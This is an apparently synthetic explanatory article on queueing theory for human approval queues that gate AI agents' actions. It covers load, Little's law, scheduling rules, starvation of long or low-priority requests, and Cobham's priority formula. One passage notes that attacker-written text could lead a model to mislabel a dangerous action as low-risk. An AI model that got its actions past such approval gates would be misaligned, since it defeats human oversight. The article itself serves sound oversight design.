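# Starvation and fairness in queues for human approval of automated actions

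## What an approval queue is and how its load is measured

An approval queue is a list of proposed automated actions, called requests, that may not run until a person approves them. Organisations build these queues for software that acts on its own. Today this software is often an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by running commands, calling other programs or sending messages. Software can propose actions faster than people can judge them, so requests pile up, and a scheduling rule determines which one the reviewer sees next. Under some rules, a request can wait indefinitely while the reviewer handles others, which computer scientists call starvation.

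### The path of one request

When an automated system proposes an action, a gate, which is software between the system and whatever the action would change, checks whether a person must approve it. If not, the action runs at once. Otherwise the request waits in the approval queue until a reviewer picks it up. The reviewer approves or refuses the request, and the system then runs or drops the action. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) calls the human part a review episode, which pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly.

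The Amazon Web Services design guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes how an automated workflow waits for human approval. The workflow issues a token that identifies the paused step, then stops. An approval application receives the token, presents the decision to the reviewer, and reports success or failure with the same token. The page recommends that fixed rules make the final decision about whether an action needs approval. A language model that reads the same untrusted text as the request could mislabel a dangerous action as low-risk if an attacker wrote the text to cause that mistake.

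A job waiting for approval can use almost no computing resources. Apache Airflow is an open-source tool that runs scheduled jobs. Its manual, *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*, explains that since version 3.3 a job awaiting a reviewer gives up its place on the machine, whereas earlier versions held the place for the whole review. The newer design is more efficient, but a long backlog puts little strain on the software, so somebody has to look at the queue to notice it.

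Coding agents are a familiar setting for approval queues. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users for approval before it ran commands or modified files, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic changed that default in August 2026 for new sessions on several paid plans. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), these sessions send each command through an automated classifier instead, and return to manual approval after the classifier blocks three commands in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

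Payments and purchase orders can also go through an approval queue. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, treats payments as irreversible actions that call for a human checkpoint, and suggests letting users set an amount above which a purchase needs approval. A purchasing agent might order printer paper unattended while a large equipment order waits for a manager. In content moderation, a system proposes to remove a post and a moderator confirms or overrules it. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses one queueing model for moderation decisions, insurance claims, legal files and code changes, because all of them compete for the attention of a few qualified people.

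One developer watching one agent hardly has a queue, because the agent stops and waits for the developer to answer. A queue forms when many agents send requests to the same reviewers, or when agents keep working while the reviewers are away.

### Which actions join the queue

Official design guidance sorts actions mainly by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has three tiers:

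- Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and run without a person.
- Notify actions carry medium risk. They also run, but an operator learns of them.
- Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and wait for explicit permission.

Only actions in the approve tier enter the approval queue. AWS also uses an automated filter to remove proposals that clearly break policy before they reach reviewers, so that people see the ambiguous cases. A gate that works well therefore removes both the easy approvals and the easy refusals. Reviewers get fewer requests, but probably harder ones, and the average review takes longer.

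The guidance documents differ on which actions need approval. Under the tiers above, a low-risk, reversible change to a file would run without approval. Under the AWS security guidance, only read-only operations run without approval as a baseline. Low-risk writes need a single reviewer, and financial transactions, data deletion and external communications need stricter approval, possibly by several people. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves only significant steps such as any payment, approves only critical steps such as a payment above a set amount, or at most audits afterwards.

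*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people any action that is high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. Novelty and confidence depend on the particular request, so one deletion may need human approval when another does not.

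Permissions that cover more than one request also shrink the queue. IMDA reports that in Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, reading a file needs no approval, an approval to edit files lasts for one session, and an approval of a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. Later commands of the same kind then bypass the queue unless a monitor flags one as suspicious.

### Arrival rate, review time and load

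The arrival rate is the number of requests that join the queue per hour. The review time is how long a reviewer works on one request, excluding the time the request waits in the queue. The load is the arrival rate multiplied by the review time, and it measures the share of reviewer time that arriving requests require.

In a hypothetical example, one reviewer handles two kinds of request. Routine requests are quick to review. Requests for complicated, riskier actions, such as changing the structure of a live customer database, take longer. The numbers are for illustration only.

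| | Arrivals per hour | Review time | Work arriving per hour | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick requests | 15 | 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.5 |
| Long requests | 1.2 | 20 minutes | 24 minutes | 0.4 |
| Together | 16.2 | 3⅓ minutes on average | 54 minutes | 0.9 |

In this example, review times are fixed and requests follow a Poisson process, meaning they arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. The reviewer has six spare minutes in an average hour, but a queue still forms because random arrivals sometimes cluster and a long review makes other requests wait. During one 20-minute review, an average of five quick requests arrive.

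According to Bartolucci and Vivo, such a queue settles down only if the load stays below 1. At 1 or more, work arrives at least as fast as the reviewer can finish it, and waits grow without bound. At a load of 1.2, 72 minutes of work arrives every hour, so the backlog grows by 96 minutes over an eight-hour day. Waits become long well before the load reaches 1. Bartolucci and Vivo's formula for the average wait contains the factor load ÷ (1 − load), which is 1 at a load of 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95.

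A load of 0.9 therefore leaves little room for change, and a small increase in the share of actions the gate holds back can push it above 1. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) computes the arrival rate at the reviewers as the rate of all decisions times the share that the software hands to people. If agents propose 324 actions an hour and the gate holds back 5 percent, 16.2 an hour reach the reviewer, as in the example. If the gate holds back 6 percent, with the same mix of quick and long reviews, the load rises to 1.08.

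*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines supervisory load as the number of outputs times the review time of each, and compares it with the time that reviewers have. Small increases in the two factors compound. If requests rise by 8 percent and reviews take 4 percent longer, demand grows by about 12 percent, which is enough to raise the ratio of demand to available time from 0.9 to just over 1. The time available matters as much, since a reviewer who spends ten minutes of every hour on something else has 50 minutes for 54 minutes of work.

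### Little's law

Load compares demand with capacity. Little's law connects how many requests are present with how long they stay:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of requests in the system, λ (lambda) is the arrival rate, and W is the average time a request spends there. If six requests arrive per hour and each spends half an hour between arrival and decision, the system contains three on average.

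In *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, Little (2011) gives a physical reason for the theorem he proved in 1961: while an item is in the queue, it both adds to the queue's length and accumulates waiting time. For example, suppose 48 requests arrive during an eight-hour day that begins and ends with an empty queue, and together they spend 24 hours in the system. On average, three requests were present at a time (24 hours ÷ 8 hours), and each stayed half an hour (24 hours ÷ 48 requests).

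This argument does not depend on the order of service, so the law holds under every scheduling rule. It also holds for each class of request separately, so it can be used to find which requests wait longest. Suppose that, on average, three quick requests and three long ones are waiting in the example. The average wait is 3 ÷ 15 hours, or 12 minutes, for the quick requests and 3 ÷ 1.2 hours, or two and a half hours, for the long ones. A dashboard that shows six waiting requests hides this difference. AWS advises operators to monitor the depth of the approval queue, which is the number of requests waiting. Reid and colleagues would also track the queue's age, which is a better warning sign when the requests kept waiting belong to a rare class.

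Little's law gives the reviewer's load when it is applied only to requests under review. If 15 quick requests arrive each hour and each takes two minutes to review, an average of 0.5 quick requests are under review. Little cautions that over a finite period the law can be used for measurement but not for forecasting. It fits the records of a past day exactly, but predicting tomorrow's waits requires a model of the arrivals, the review times and the scheduling rule.

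### How the reviewer's next request is chosen

Four rules cover most of what designers propose for such queues:

- First come, first served: the reviewer takes requests in order of arrival.
- Shortest review first: the waiting request with the shortest expected review time goes next.
- Strict priority: the reviewer starts no request of a lower class while one of a higher class waits.
- Aging: a request's priority rises the longer it waits.

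Each rule applies only when the reviewer becomes free. Reviewers rarely interrupt a review, since they would have to reread much of the material later. Queueing theorists call this non-preemptive service. Even a request with the highest priority has to wait about 20 minutes if it arrives just after the reviewer has started a 20-minute review.

### Long waits, unlimited waits and undecided requests

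"Stuck in the queue" can describe different conditions, including a long wait that eventually ends. At a load of 0.95, requests may wait for hours, but the queue empties from time to time and the average wait stabilizes.

Waits can grow without limit because of overload or starvation. Under overload, the whole backlog keeps growing. If the reviewer works in order of arrival, each request is still reviewed eventually, though later requests tend to wait longer than earlier ones. Under starvation, the scheduling rule allows the reviewer to pass over a request, or a whole class of requests, without limit while serving others. Adding reviewers ends overload once capacity exceeds demand, but whether it also helps a starved class depends on the scheduling rule.

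A request can leave the queue without anyone deciding it. In Apache Airflow, a review can stay open indefinitely unless the user sets a time limit. With a four-hour limit, the job fails if nobody has responded by then (other systems may escalate the request or apply a default answer). Such a timeout caps the recorded waits without adding any decisions. Little's law does not distinguish timeouts from decisions, because both count as departures.

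### Starvation as a failure of liveness

The term "starvation" comes from the study of programs that share a resource only one of them may use at a time. In *Session 9 Liveness*, a lesson on checking algorithms by computer, Lamport calls an algorithm starvation free if every process that requests access eventually gets it. One of his exercises has several processes sharing a simple lock. Only one process can hold the lock at a time, and whenever any process is requesting it, some process gets it. The checking program still finds a possible run in which one process waits forever while others repeatedly take and release the lock. The equivalent in an approval queue is a request that is never reviewed while the reviewer keeps deciding others.

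Weak fairness, the usual minimum requirement on such algorithms, does not rule out a run in which a request waits forever. It requires a step to happen eventually only if the step stays possible without interruption. A waiting request can be opened only when the reviewer is free, and this possibility is interrupted whenever the reviewer opens another request. Lamport therefore needs strong fairness, which requires a step to happen eventually if it becomes possible infinitely often.

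Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and any violation occurs at an identifiable point. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, which remains possible after any finite sequence of events. They class first come, first served as a safety property, because it is violated the moment someone serves a later request before an earlier one. Guaranteed service, which means that every request is eventually satisfied, is a liveness property, and starvation is a violation of it.

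An approval gate is meant to ensure that no action in the approve tier runs without approval, which is a safety property in this technical sense. Starvation need not violate this property, because a starved action does not run. Even a gate that never approved anything would satisfy it. But starvation can still cause harm in the ordinary sense, for instance when the starved request is to revoke a stolen password.

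You cannot tell from a finite log that a request will wait forever, because a request that has waited three weeks may still be reviewed tomorrow. Showing starvation requires reasoning from the scheduling rule and the pattern of arrivals.

Managers seldom care whether a request will be decided "eventually". Wayne, in *safety and liveness*, says that specifications in practice carry implicit timescales, so he would count a message about brunch that arrives ten days late as a liveness violation. Lamport treats any promise with a time limit as a safety property, since one can see at the deadline whether it held. By his definition, "every request gets a decision within four hours" and "no request closes undecided" are both safety properties. Lamport still thinks it is worth asking whether an algorithm eventually finishes, because one that never finishes will not finish within a billion years either.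 Likewise, if a scheduling rule for reviewers allows starvation, it cannot guarantee that every request will meet any deadline, however long.

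## First come, first served and shortest review first

Queues generally run in order of arrival when nobody knows how long each job will take, as Mitzenmacher and Shahout (2025) note in *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs*, a survey of scheduling with estimated job lengths. If estimates are available, taking the shortest request first cuts the average wait. For the reviewer who receives 15 two-minute requests and 1.2 twenty-minute requests an hour, the average falls from 45 minutes to 15, but the average wait for the long requests doubles to 90 minutes.

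### The average wait in order of arrival

Under first come, first served, a new request waits until the reviewer has finished the current review and every request already in line.

An arriving request waits an average of 4.5 minutes for the review in progress to finish. The reviewer spends 50 percent of the time on quick reviews, which have an average of one minute left when a request arrives, and 40 percent on long reviews, which have an average of ten minutes left. The reviewer is free for the remaining 10 percent, when a request doesn't have to wait. This gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.5 minutes.

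Little's law gives the time for the requests already in line. If W is the average wait, the number of requests in line is the arrival rate times W. Multiplying that number by the average review time gives the work in line, which equals the load times W. So

W = 4.5 + 0.9 × W

and therefore W = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 minutes. Quick and long requests both wait 45 minutes on average, because a request's length has no effect on its place in line. The line holds about 12 requests on average.

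The general result is the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula, which carries the names of two mathematicians who worked on it around 1930. It applies to a single reviewer and Poisson arrivals. Bartolucci and Vivo write it as a product of three factors:

W = (load ÷ (1 − load)) × ((1 + c²) ÷ 2) × m

- The first factor, which is 9 at the example's load, measures congestion.
- The second factor measures how much review times vary. Here c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. It would be 0 if every review took equally long. In the example it is 2, so the factor is 1.5.
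- The last factor, m, is the mean review time, which is 3⅓ minutes.

Multiplying 9 × 1.5 × 3⅓ gives 45 minutes again. Faster reviews shorten the wait by reducing both the mean review time and the load. If every review in the example took half as long, the load would fall to 0.45 and the average wait to about two minutes.

Requests that arrive in bursts wait longer than the formula predicts. For this case, Bartolucci and Vivo suggest Kingman's approximation, which replaces the 1 in the variability factor with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. This measure is 1 for Poisson arrivals. If it were 4, the average wait in the example would double to 90 minutes.

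### How a few long reviews hold up the rest

Only 7 percent of the requests in the example are long, but they cause most of the waiting. They account for 4 of the 4.5 minutes left on the review in progress. If every review took the same 3⅓ minutes, the load would still be 0.9, but the average wait would be 15 minutes. If the long requests went to another reviewer, the quick ones would wait one minute on average.

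Engineers use the term head-of-line blocking when a long job at the front of a line holds up many short ones behind it. During one 20-minute review, five quick requests typically arrive, and together they need ten minutes of review. More arrive while the reviewer works through those five, so clearing the line takes about 20 minutes even if no other long request arrives. One long review therefore disrupts the queue for about 40 minutes in total.

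The problem is worst when job lengths are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely long jobs are rare but make up much of the work. *Heavy-Tailed Limits for Medium Size Jobs and Comparison Scheduling* (2008) warns that first come, first served can let one very large job occupy the server and cause very large delays. For heavy-tailed distributions with infinite variance, the formula gives an infinite average wait even at a low load. Real reviews have a maximum length, but c² can still be large, so a manager who tracks only the average review time will underestimate the wait.

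Despite these delays, no request starves at a load below 1. Later arrivals can't get ahead of a request already in line, so the finite amount of work ahead of it only shrinks, and the reviewer eventually reaches it.

First come, first served gives urgent requests no priority. A request to revoke a stolen password might take two minutes to review, but it would wait 45 minutes on average, just like a request to order printer paper. If someone moves the password request to the front, the queue no longer runs in order of arrival.

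Picking requests at random would also give an average wait of 45 minutes. To lower the average without adding capacity, the scheduling rule has to use information about how long each review will take.

### Why shortest review first minimises the average wait

Suppose three requests are waiting, one that takes 20 minutes to review and two that take 2 minutes each. If the reviewer starts with the long one, the three wait 0, 20 and 22 minutes, or 42 minutes in total. If the reviewer leaves it until last, they wait 0, 2 and 4 minutes, or 6 in total.

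An exchange argument proves in general that reviewing requests from shortest to longest gives the lowest average wait. Suppose a longer request comes directly before a shorter one, and the two are swapped. The shorter request now starts earlier by the length of the longer review, and the longer request starts later by the length of the shorter review. All other waits stay the same, because the pair takes the same total time in either order. Swapping a 20-minute request with a 2-minute one therefore saves 20 − 2 = 18 minutes of total waiting. Any order that does not run from shortest to longest contains such a pair, so a swap can always reduce its total wait, and therefore its average.

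This proof covers a fixed set of requests. When requests keep arriving, shortest review first can turn out badly on a particular day. The reviewer might start a 20-minute review one minute before two quick requests arrive, when waiting that minute would have been better. But reviewers cannot foresee random arrivals. *Scheduling with Predictions and the Price of Misprediction* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) states that, under standard assumptions such as Poisson arrivals, the rule minimises the average time if jobs run without interruption.

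Mitzenmacher also gives the standard formula for the average wait of each class when shorter classes go first:

W = R ÷ ((1 − a) × (1 − b))

Here R is the average time left on the review in progress, a is the load from shorter classes, and b is that load plus the class's own load. In the example, R is still 4.5 minutes. Quick requests have no shorter class ahead of them, so they wait 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 9 minutes. Long requests wait 4.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 90 minutes. Since 15 of every 16.2 requests are quick, the average wait over all requests is (15 × 9 + 1.2 × 90) ÷ 16.2 = 15 minutes.

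Shortest review first doesn't add to the reviewer's work. About 40 minutes of unstarted work is in line under either rule. With first come, first served, that is about 12 requests on average, most of them quick, but with shortest review first it is only about four, because the quick ones leave sooner. By Little's law, fewer requests in line means a shorter average wait.

Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues, in *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*, measured a similar effect on a web server. When the server divided its capacity equally among open requests, as it normally did, it had three to five times as many open connections, depending on the load, as when it favoured the requests with the least data left to send.

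The proof also assumes a single reviewer. A natural extension to a team of k reviewers is to have them work on the k shortest requests. *Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads* (2025) studies this rule for jobs that servers can interrupt. The rule performs very well, but earlier work proved it optimal only at loads close to capacity. The paper presents a different rule that has a lower average response time at every load with two or more servers.

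### How long reviews starve

A long request waits an average of 90 minutes: 4.5 for the review in progress, 4.5 for quick requests already in line, 36 for earlier long requests, and 45 for quick requests that arrive after it. If requests were reviewed in order of arrival, later ones would not add to its wait.

A small increase in quick requests can therefore make long ones wait much longer. The table shows average waits as quick requests arrive more often, with long requests still arriving at 1.2 an hour.

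| Quick arrivals per hour | Load | All requests, in order of arrival | Quick requests, shortest first | Long requests, shortest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.90 | 45 minutes | 9.0 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 16 | 0.93 | 68 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 17 | 0.97 | 137 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| 18 | 1.00 | No limit | 11.5 minutes | No limit |

Three extra quick requests an hour add only 2.5 minutes to the wait for quick requests, so most requesters would notice little difference. But the average wait for long requests now grows without limit. At 30 quick requests an hour, the reviewer would have no time left for long ones.

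Real review times usually spread over a range instead of falling into two classes. For a request that takes x minutes to review, Mitzenmacher's formula becomes

W(x) = R ÷ (1 − load from requests no longer than x)²

Under shortest review first, the wait for a request of length x grows without limit as the load from requests of that length or shorter approaches 1. Overload therefore affects the longest reviews first, while shorter ones continue to move through the queue.

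If arrivals are random and the total load is below 1, the quick requests sometimes run out and every long request eventually gets its turn, though there is no fixed limit on how long it waits. Approval requests may also depend on earlier approvals. Harchol-Balter and colleagues distinguish open systems, where new requests arrive regardless of what happens to earlier ones, from closed systems, where each completed request triggers the next. An agent that waits for approval before planning its next action resembles a closed system.

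Two such agents are enough to starve a long request. Suppose each submits requests that take two minutes to review, and needs less than two minutes after an approval to submit the next one. Whenever the reviewer finishes one agent's request, the other's is already waiting, so a 20-minute request never gets its turn, even though the line never contains more than two requests.

The average wait may not reveal starvation. *Online Scheduling on Identical Machines using SRPT* (2010) describes a case where two equally long jobs arrive at the start and another arrives each time the server could finish one. Suppose each job takes an hour and nine more arrive after the first two. If the server takes them in order of arrival, the first job does not wait and the other ten wait one hour each. If the server always prefers the newest job to the second one, the second job waits ten hours and the others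 do not wait. The total is ten hours either way, so both schedules have the same average.

In an approval queue, the long reviews are often the complex actions, because the reviewer has to work out what else each change would affect. Bartolucci and Vivo's model gives a further reason. In the model, a reviewer should skip outputs whose risk is below a threshold. Above it, the best review time is

(1 ÷ κ) × ln(κ × K × π ÷ θ)

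where π is the perceived probability of an error, K is the cost of missing it, θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, and κ measures how quickly review finds errors. Doubling the cost of a missed error adds ln 2 ÷ κ to the review time. With κ at 2 per hour, this is about 21 minutes. If reviewers behave roughly this way, shortest review first puts the requests with the most at stake last, as can happen without any formal rule when reviewers choose easy cases themselves.

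The link between length and risk is imperfect. A command that deletes a database can be one line long, while a harmless report may take an hour to read. The formula also describes how long an efficient reviewer should spend, which may differ from how long real reviewers do spend.

### Why computer scientists worry less about starvation

Computer scientists have long known that favouring short jobs can starve long ones. *PSBS* (2014) calls this "nevertheless worrying" but says it appears to be rare in practice. Much of the support for that view comes from work on shortest remaining processing time, a rule that has a computer always work on the job with the least work left. If a shorter job arrives, the computer interrupts the current one and resumes it later.

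Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001), in *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling*, compared this rule with processor sharing, in which all jobs run at once and get equal shares of the computer's capacity. Many engineers considered processor sharing fairer because it delays every job in proportion to its length. Bansal and Harchol-Balter assumed a single server with Poisson arrivals, concentrated on heavy-tailed job lengths, and found that the unfairness to large jobs was "surprisingly small". They also derived formulas for the average time a job of each length takes under overload.

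Harchol-Balter (2013), in *Scheduling*, presents a related result, the All-Can-Win theorem. If the load is below one half, jobs of every length finish at least as soon on average under shortest remaining processing time as under processor sharing, whatever the distribution of job lengths. The theorem does not cover a queue at a load of 0.9, so whether the result holds in busy systems depends on that distribution.

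In web server experiments by Harchol-Balter and colleagues, only 500 of a million requests finished later than under equal sharing, even at a load of 0.95, the highest they tested. In one test where each user made several requests in a row, the largest 1 percent of requests took 1.09 seconds on average, compared with 1.12 under equal sharing. The largest request took longer, 9.5 seconds instead of 8.0.

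They explain this mainly by the heavy tail of file sizes, where a tiny fraction of the requests makes up more than half of the load. A large request outside that fraction competes with less than half of the load when smaller requests go first, but with all of it under equal sharing. The largest request has to wait for an idle moment, which comes fairly soon unless the load is very close to 1. Once it starts, its remaining size shrinks, so fewer new arrivals can interrupt it.

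These results apply poorly to human approval, partly because they use equal sharing as the comparison. Under equal sharing, a job's average total time is its length divided by (1 − load), or ten times its length at a load of 0.9. The next table applies this formula to the example, and its times include the review itself.

| Rule | Quick request | Long request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 47 minutes | 65 minutes | 48 minutes |
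| Shortest review first | 11 minutes | 110 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Equal sharing | 20 minutes | 200 minutes | 33 minutes |

Both short and long requests finish sooner under shortest review first than under equal sharing, which fits Bansal and Harchol-Balter's conclusion. But a reviewer cannot work on a dozen requests at once, so the realistic alternative is first come, first served. Long requests take 45 minutes longer under shortest review first than under first come, first served.

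The results also depend on jobs being interruptible. A web server that stops sending a large file can later continue from the same point, but an interrupted reviewer would have to reread the request. In the worst case, where every interruption means starting over, a 20-minute review could finish only if no quick request arrived during those 20 minutes. With 15 quick requests an hour, the chance that none arrives in a given 20 minutes is less than 1 percent.

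If reviewers never interrupt a review, a long request can't be set aside once its review has started, but quick requests have to wait for it to finish. In the example, allowing interruptions that took no extra time would cut the quick requests' average wait from nine minutes to about one. *Scheduling With Inexact Job Sizes* (2019) evaluates only rules that allow interruptions, on the grounds that other rules do "definitely worse" when job lengths are very uneven.

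In simulations reported by Mitzenmacher and Shahout, allowing interruptions helped much more when job lengths varied widely. The simulations sorted jobs into predicted short and predicted long at a load of 0.9. With heavy-tailed lengths, interruptions cut the average total time from 10.6 times the mean job length to 5.8. With more even lengths (an exponential distribution), they cut it only from 6.4 to 6.0.

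Review times probably also vary less than web file sizes. The files in the experiments ranged from under a kilobyte to over a megabyte, a factor of more than a thousand, while the longest reviews in the example take ten times as long as the shortest. Harchol-Balter and colleagues' argument is strongest when a few enormous jobs make up most of the load.

### When the review time is a guess

An approval queue has to sort requests by predicted review time because nobody knows exactly how long a review will take until it is over, whereas a file's size is known before a web server sends it.

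Even poor predictions of review length can preserve most of the benefit of taking the shortest reviews first. Mitzenmacher studied jobs with exponentially distributed lengths, where each job's predicted length was drawn from an exponential distribution whose mean was the job's true length. These predictions are very noisy. About one in ten predictions for a 20-minute review would be under two minutes. The table gives the average total time, without interruptions, as a multiple of the mean job length.

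| Load | In order of arrival | Shortest predicted first | Shortest first, true lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 29.1 | 18.5 |

Mitzenmacher defines the price of misprediction as the ratio of the average wait under predicted lengths to the average wait under true lengths. For a fixed batch of such jobs, predictions this noisy make the average wait 4/3 as long as it would be with true lengths, and having no predictions makes it twice as long. Predictions help as long as they put most pairs of jobs in the right order, even if the predicted times are far off.

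Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how useful the predictions are. Mitzenmacher and Shahout note that a long job predicted to be short can block many short jobs, while a short job predicted to be long mainly delays itself. They describe a system of many queues in which using the predictions was better than ignoring them even though more than half were wrong, because most errors concerned short jobs.

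If the software in the example labels one in four long requests as quick (0.3 requests an hour), the average wait rises from 9 minutes to just over 11 for requests labelled quick, and from 90 minutes to about 113 for those labelled long. The overall average rises from 15 minutes to about 17. The mislabelled requests have a shorter wait, about 11 minutes instead of 90.

Suppose the software labels 2 percent of quick requests as long, which is also 0.3 an hour. Those requests wait about 88 minutes for a two-minute review. Other requests wait slightly less than before, and the overall average rises only to about 16 minutes. A manager who watches the average would hardly notice the delays, even if one of the delayed requests was to revoke the stolen password.

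Large errors are harder to guard against. In *Uniform Bounds for Scheduling with Job Size Estimates*, Scully, Grosof and Mitzenmacher (2021) considered estimates that are always within fixed factors of the true length, such as between half and double. They looked for rules that keep the average time within a fixed multiple of the best possible. Choosing the job with the shortest estimated time remaining does not achieve this. When a job runs past its estimate, it appears to have no time left, so no new arrival can interrupt it, and short jobs pile up behind it.

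Scully and colleagues solve this by lowering a job's priority again once it has outlasted its estimate. According to Mitzenmacher and Shahout, the average time is then at most 3.5 times the best possible average, multiplied by the ratio of the largest error factor to the smallest. If estimates lie between half and double the true length, this ratio is 4, so the guarantee is no better than 14 times the best average. A simpler rule, which also interrupts jobs but ranks them by their original estimate, guarantees six times the best average. Neither guarantee applies if reviewers always finish one review before starting another.

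A reviewer could set a time limit for the first look. Mitzenmacher and Shahout describe a rule called DelayPredict, in which the server takes jobs in order of arrival but sets aside any job that exceeds the limit. The system estimates a job's length only after setting it aside, and these longer jobs wait until the server has no new ones to start. In an approval queue, a two-minute limit would let the reviewer finish the quick requests in the example on the first look. But if the reviewer remembered nothing from the first look, each long request would take 22 minutes in total, and the load would rise from 0.9 to 0.94. The long requests could still starve.

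Predicting review times can use up reviewer time. Mitzenmacher and Shahout warn that a busy system can become overloaded if the same server both makes the predictions and does the work. The reviewer in the example has six spare minutes an hour for 16.2 requests, or about 22 seconds per request. If the reviewer spends 30 seconds estimating how long each review will take, the load rises above 1.

An approach called SkipPredict reduces the time spent on estimates by giving every job a rough label of short or long and making a more careful estimate only for those labelled long. For approval requests, software could assign the rough label from the type of action, so only 1.2 requests an hour would need a careful estimate. At 30 seconds each, these estimates would take the reviewer 36 seconds an hour.

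## Strict priority and when the lower class starves

Reviewing the shortest requests first is a form of strict priority that ranks classes by length. A safety team would more likely rank by risk, which in the example puts the long requests first. Their average wait falls to 7.5 minutes, compared with 45 when requests are reviewed in order of arrival and 90 when the shortest go first. Quick requests then wait 75 minutes, and the average over all requests is 70.

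### Cobham's formula

Alan Cobham published the general formula for such waits in 1954, in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*. In his example, urgent messages go ahead of routine ones on a crowded communication channel. A routine message can move backwards in the line because every urgent arrival goes in front of it.

For one reviewer who never interrupts a review, and Poisson arrivals, Cobham's formula is the one used above for shortest review first:

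W = R ÷ ((1 − a) × (1 − b))

The classes can now be ranked by any criterion, so a is the load from all higher classes, and b is a plus the class's own load. R, the average time left on the review in progress, is still 4.5 minutes.

*Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) derives the formula from Little's law. Take two classes with loads ρ₁ (higher) and ρ₂ (lower), and average waits W₁ and W₂. A higher-class request waits for the review in progress and for the higher-class requests already in line. By Little's law, the work in those requests averages ρ₁W₁, so

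W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, which gives W₁ = R ÷ (1 − ρ₁).

A lower-class request waits for four things:

- the review in progress, R
- higher-class requests already in line, ρ₁W₁
- lower-class requests already in line, ρ₂W₂
- higher-class requests that arrive while it waits, ρ₁W₂

The first two add up to W₁. Therefore W₂ = W₁ + (ρ₁ + ρ₂)W₂, and

W₂ = W₁ ÷ (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂).

If long requests go first, they wait W₁ = 4.5 ÷ 0.6 = 7.5 minutes, and quick requests wait W₂ = 7.5 ÷ 0.1 = 75 minutes. Of those 75 minutes, 4.5 go to the review in progress, 3 to long requests already in line, 37.5 to earlier quick requests and 30 to long requests that arrive later.

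With two classes, then, the lower one waits 1 ÷ (1 − load) times as long as the higher one, whichever class is on top. The ratio is ten at a load of 0.9 and twenty at 0.95. (That long reviews also take ten times as long as quick ones is a coincidence of the example.)

In *Priority in waiting line problems*, Kesten and Runnenburg proved the formula by a different method from Cobham's, writing that they "did not understand his proof". They also derived the second moment of the wait, which can be used to calculate how widely individual waits vary.

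| Rule | Class | Average wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | Both | 45 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Quick requests first | Quick | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Quick requests first | Long | 90 minutes | 103 minutes |
| Long requests first | Long | 7.5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Long requests first | Quick | 75 minutes | 94 minutes |

A quick request that waits nearly three hours behind the long ones is only one standard deviation above its average.

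A small top class delays the other classes very little. Suppose one in fifty quick requests is urgent, such as a request to revoke a stolen password, and goes ahead of everything else. Urgent requests then arrive at a rate of 0.3 an hour, a load of 0.01. They wait 4.5 minutes, almost all of it for the review in progress to finish. The long requests in the second class wait 7.7 minutes instead of 7.5, and the remaining quick requests wait 76 minutes instead of 75.

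The benefit shrinks as the top class grows. If requesters marked half of all requests urgent, regardless of length, the urgent half would wait 8 minutes and the other half 82 minutes. If they marked nine in ten, the urgent requests would wait 24 minutes and the rest would wait almost four hours.

Agents that send requests in bursts break the assumption of Poisson arrivals. *Mean Waiting Times in Discrete-Time Priority Queues with Geometrically Distributed Idle Periods* (2026) derives explicit formulas for the average wait under one family of time-correlated arrival patterns, but notes that no such formula is available in general. For bursty requests, Cobham's numbers are best used to compare the classes.

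### The conservation law

Multiply each class's load by its average wait, and the sum is the same under all three rules.

| Rule | Quick requests | Long requests | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 0.5 × 45 = 22.5 | 0.4 × 45 = 18 | 40.5 |
| Quick requests first | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 0.4 × 90 = 36 | 40.5 |
| Long requests first | 0.5 × 75 = 37.5 | 0.4 × 7.5 = 3 | 40.5 |

*A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines* (Kleinrock, 1965) proved that this holds for a large class of scheduling rules. The sum is the average amount of unstarted work in line, in minutes. Unfinished work rises by the review time when a request arrives and falls by one minute for every minute the reviewer works, no matter which request is open, so the order cannot change the total. *Queues with Small Advice* (2020) gives average unfinished work as R ÷ (1 − load), which is 45 minutes here. Subtracting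 the 4.5 minutes left on the review in progress leaves 40.5 minutes in line.

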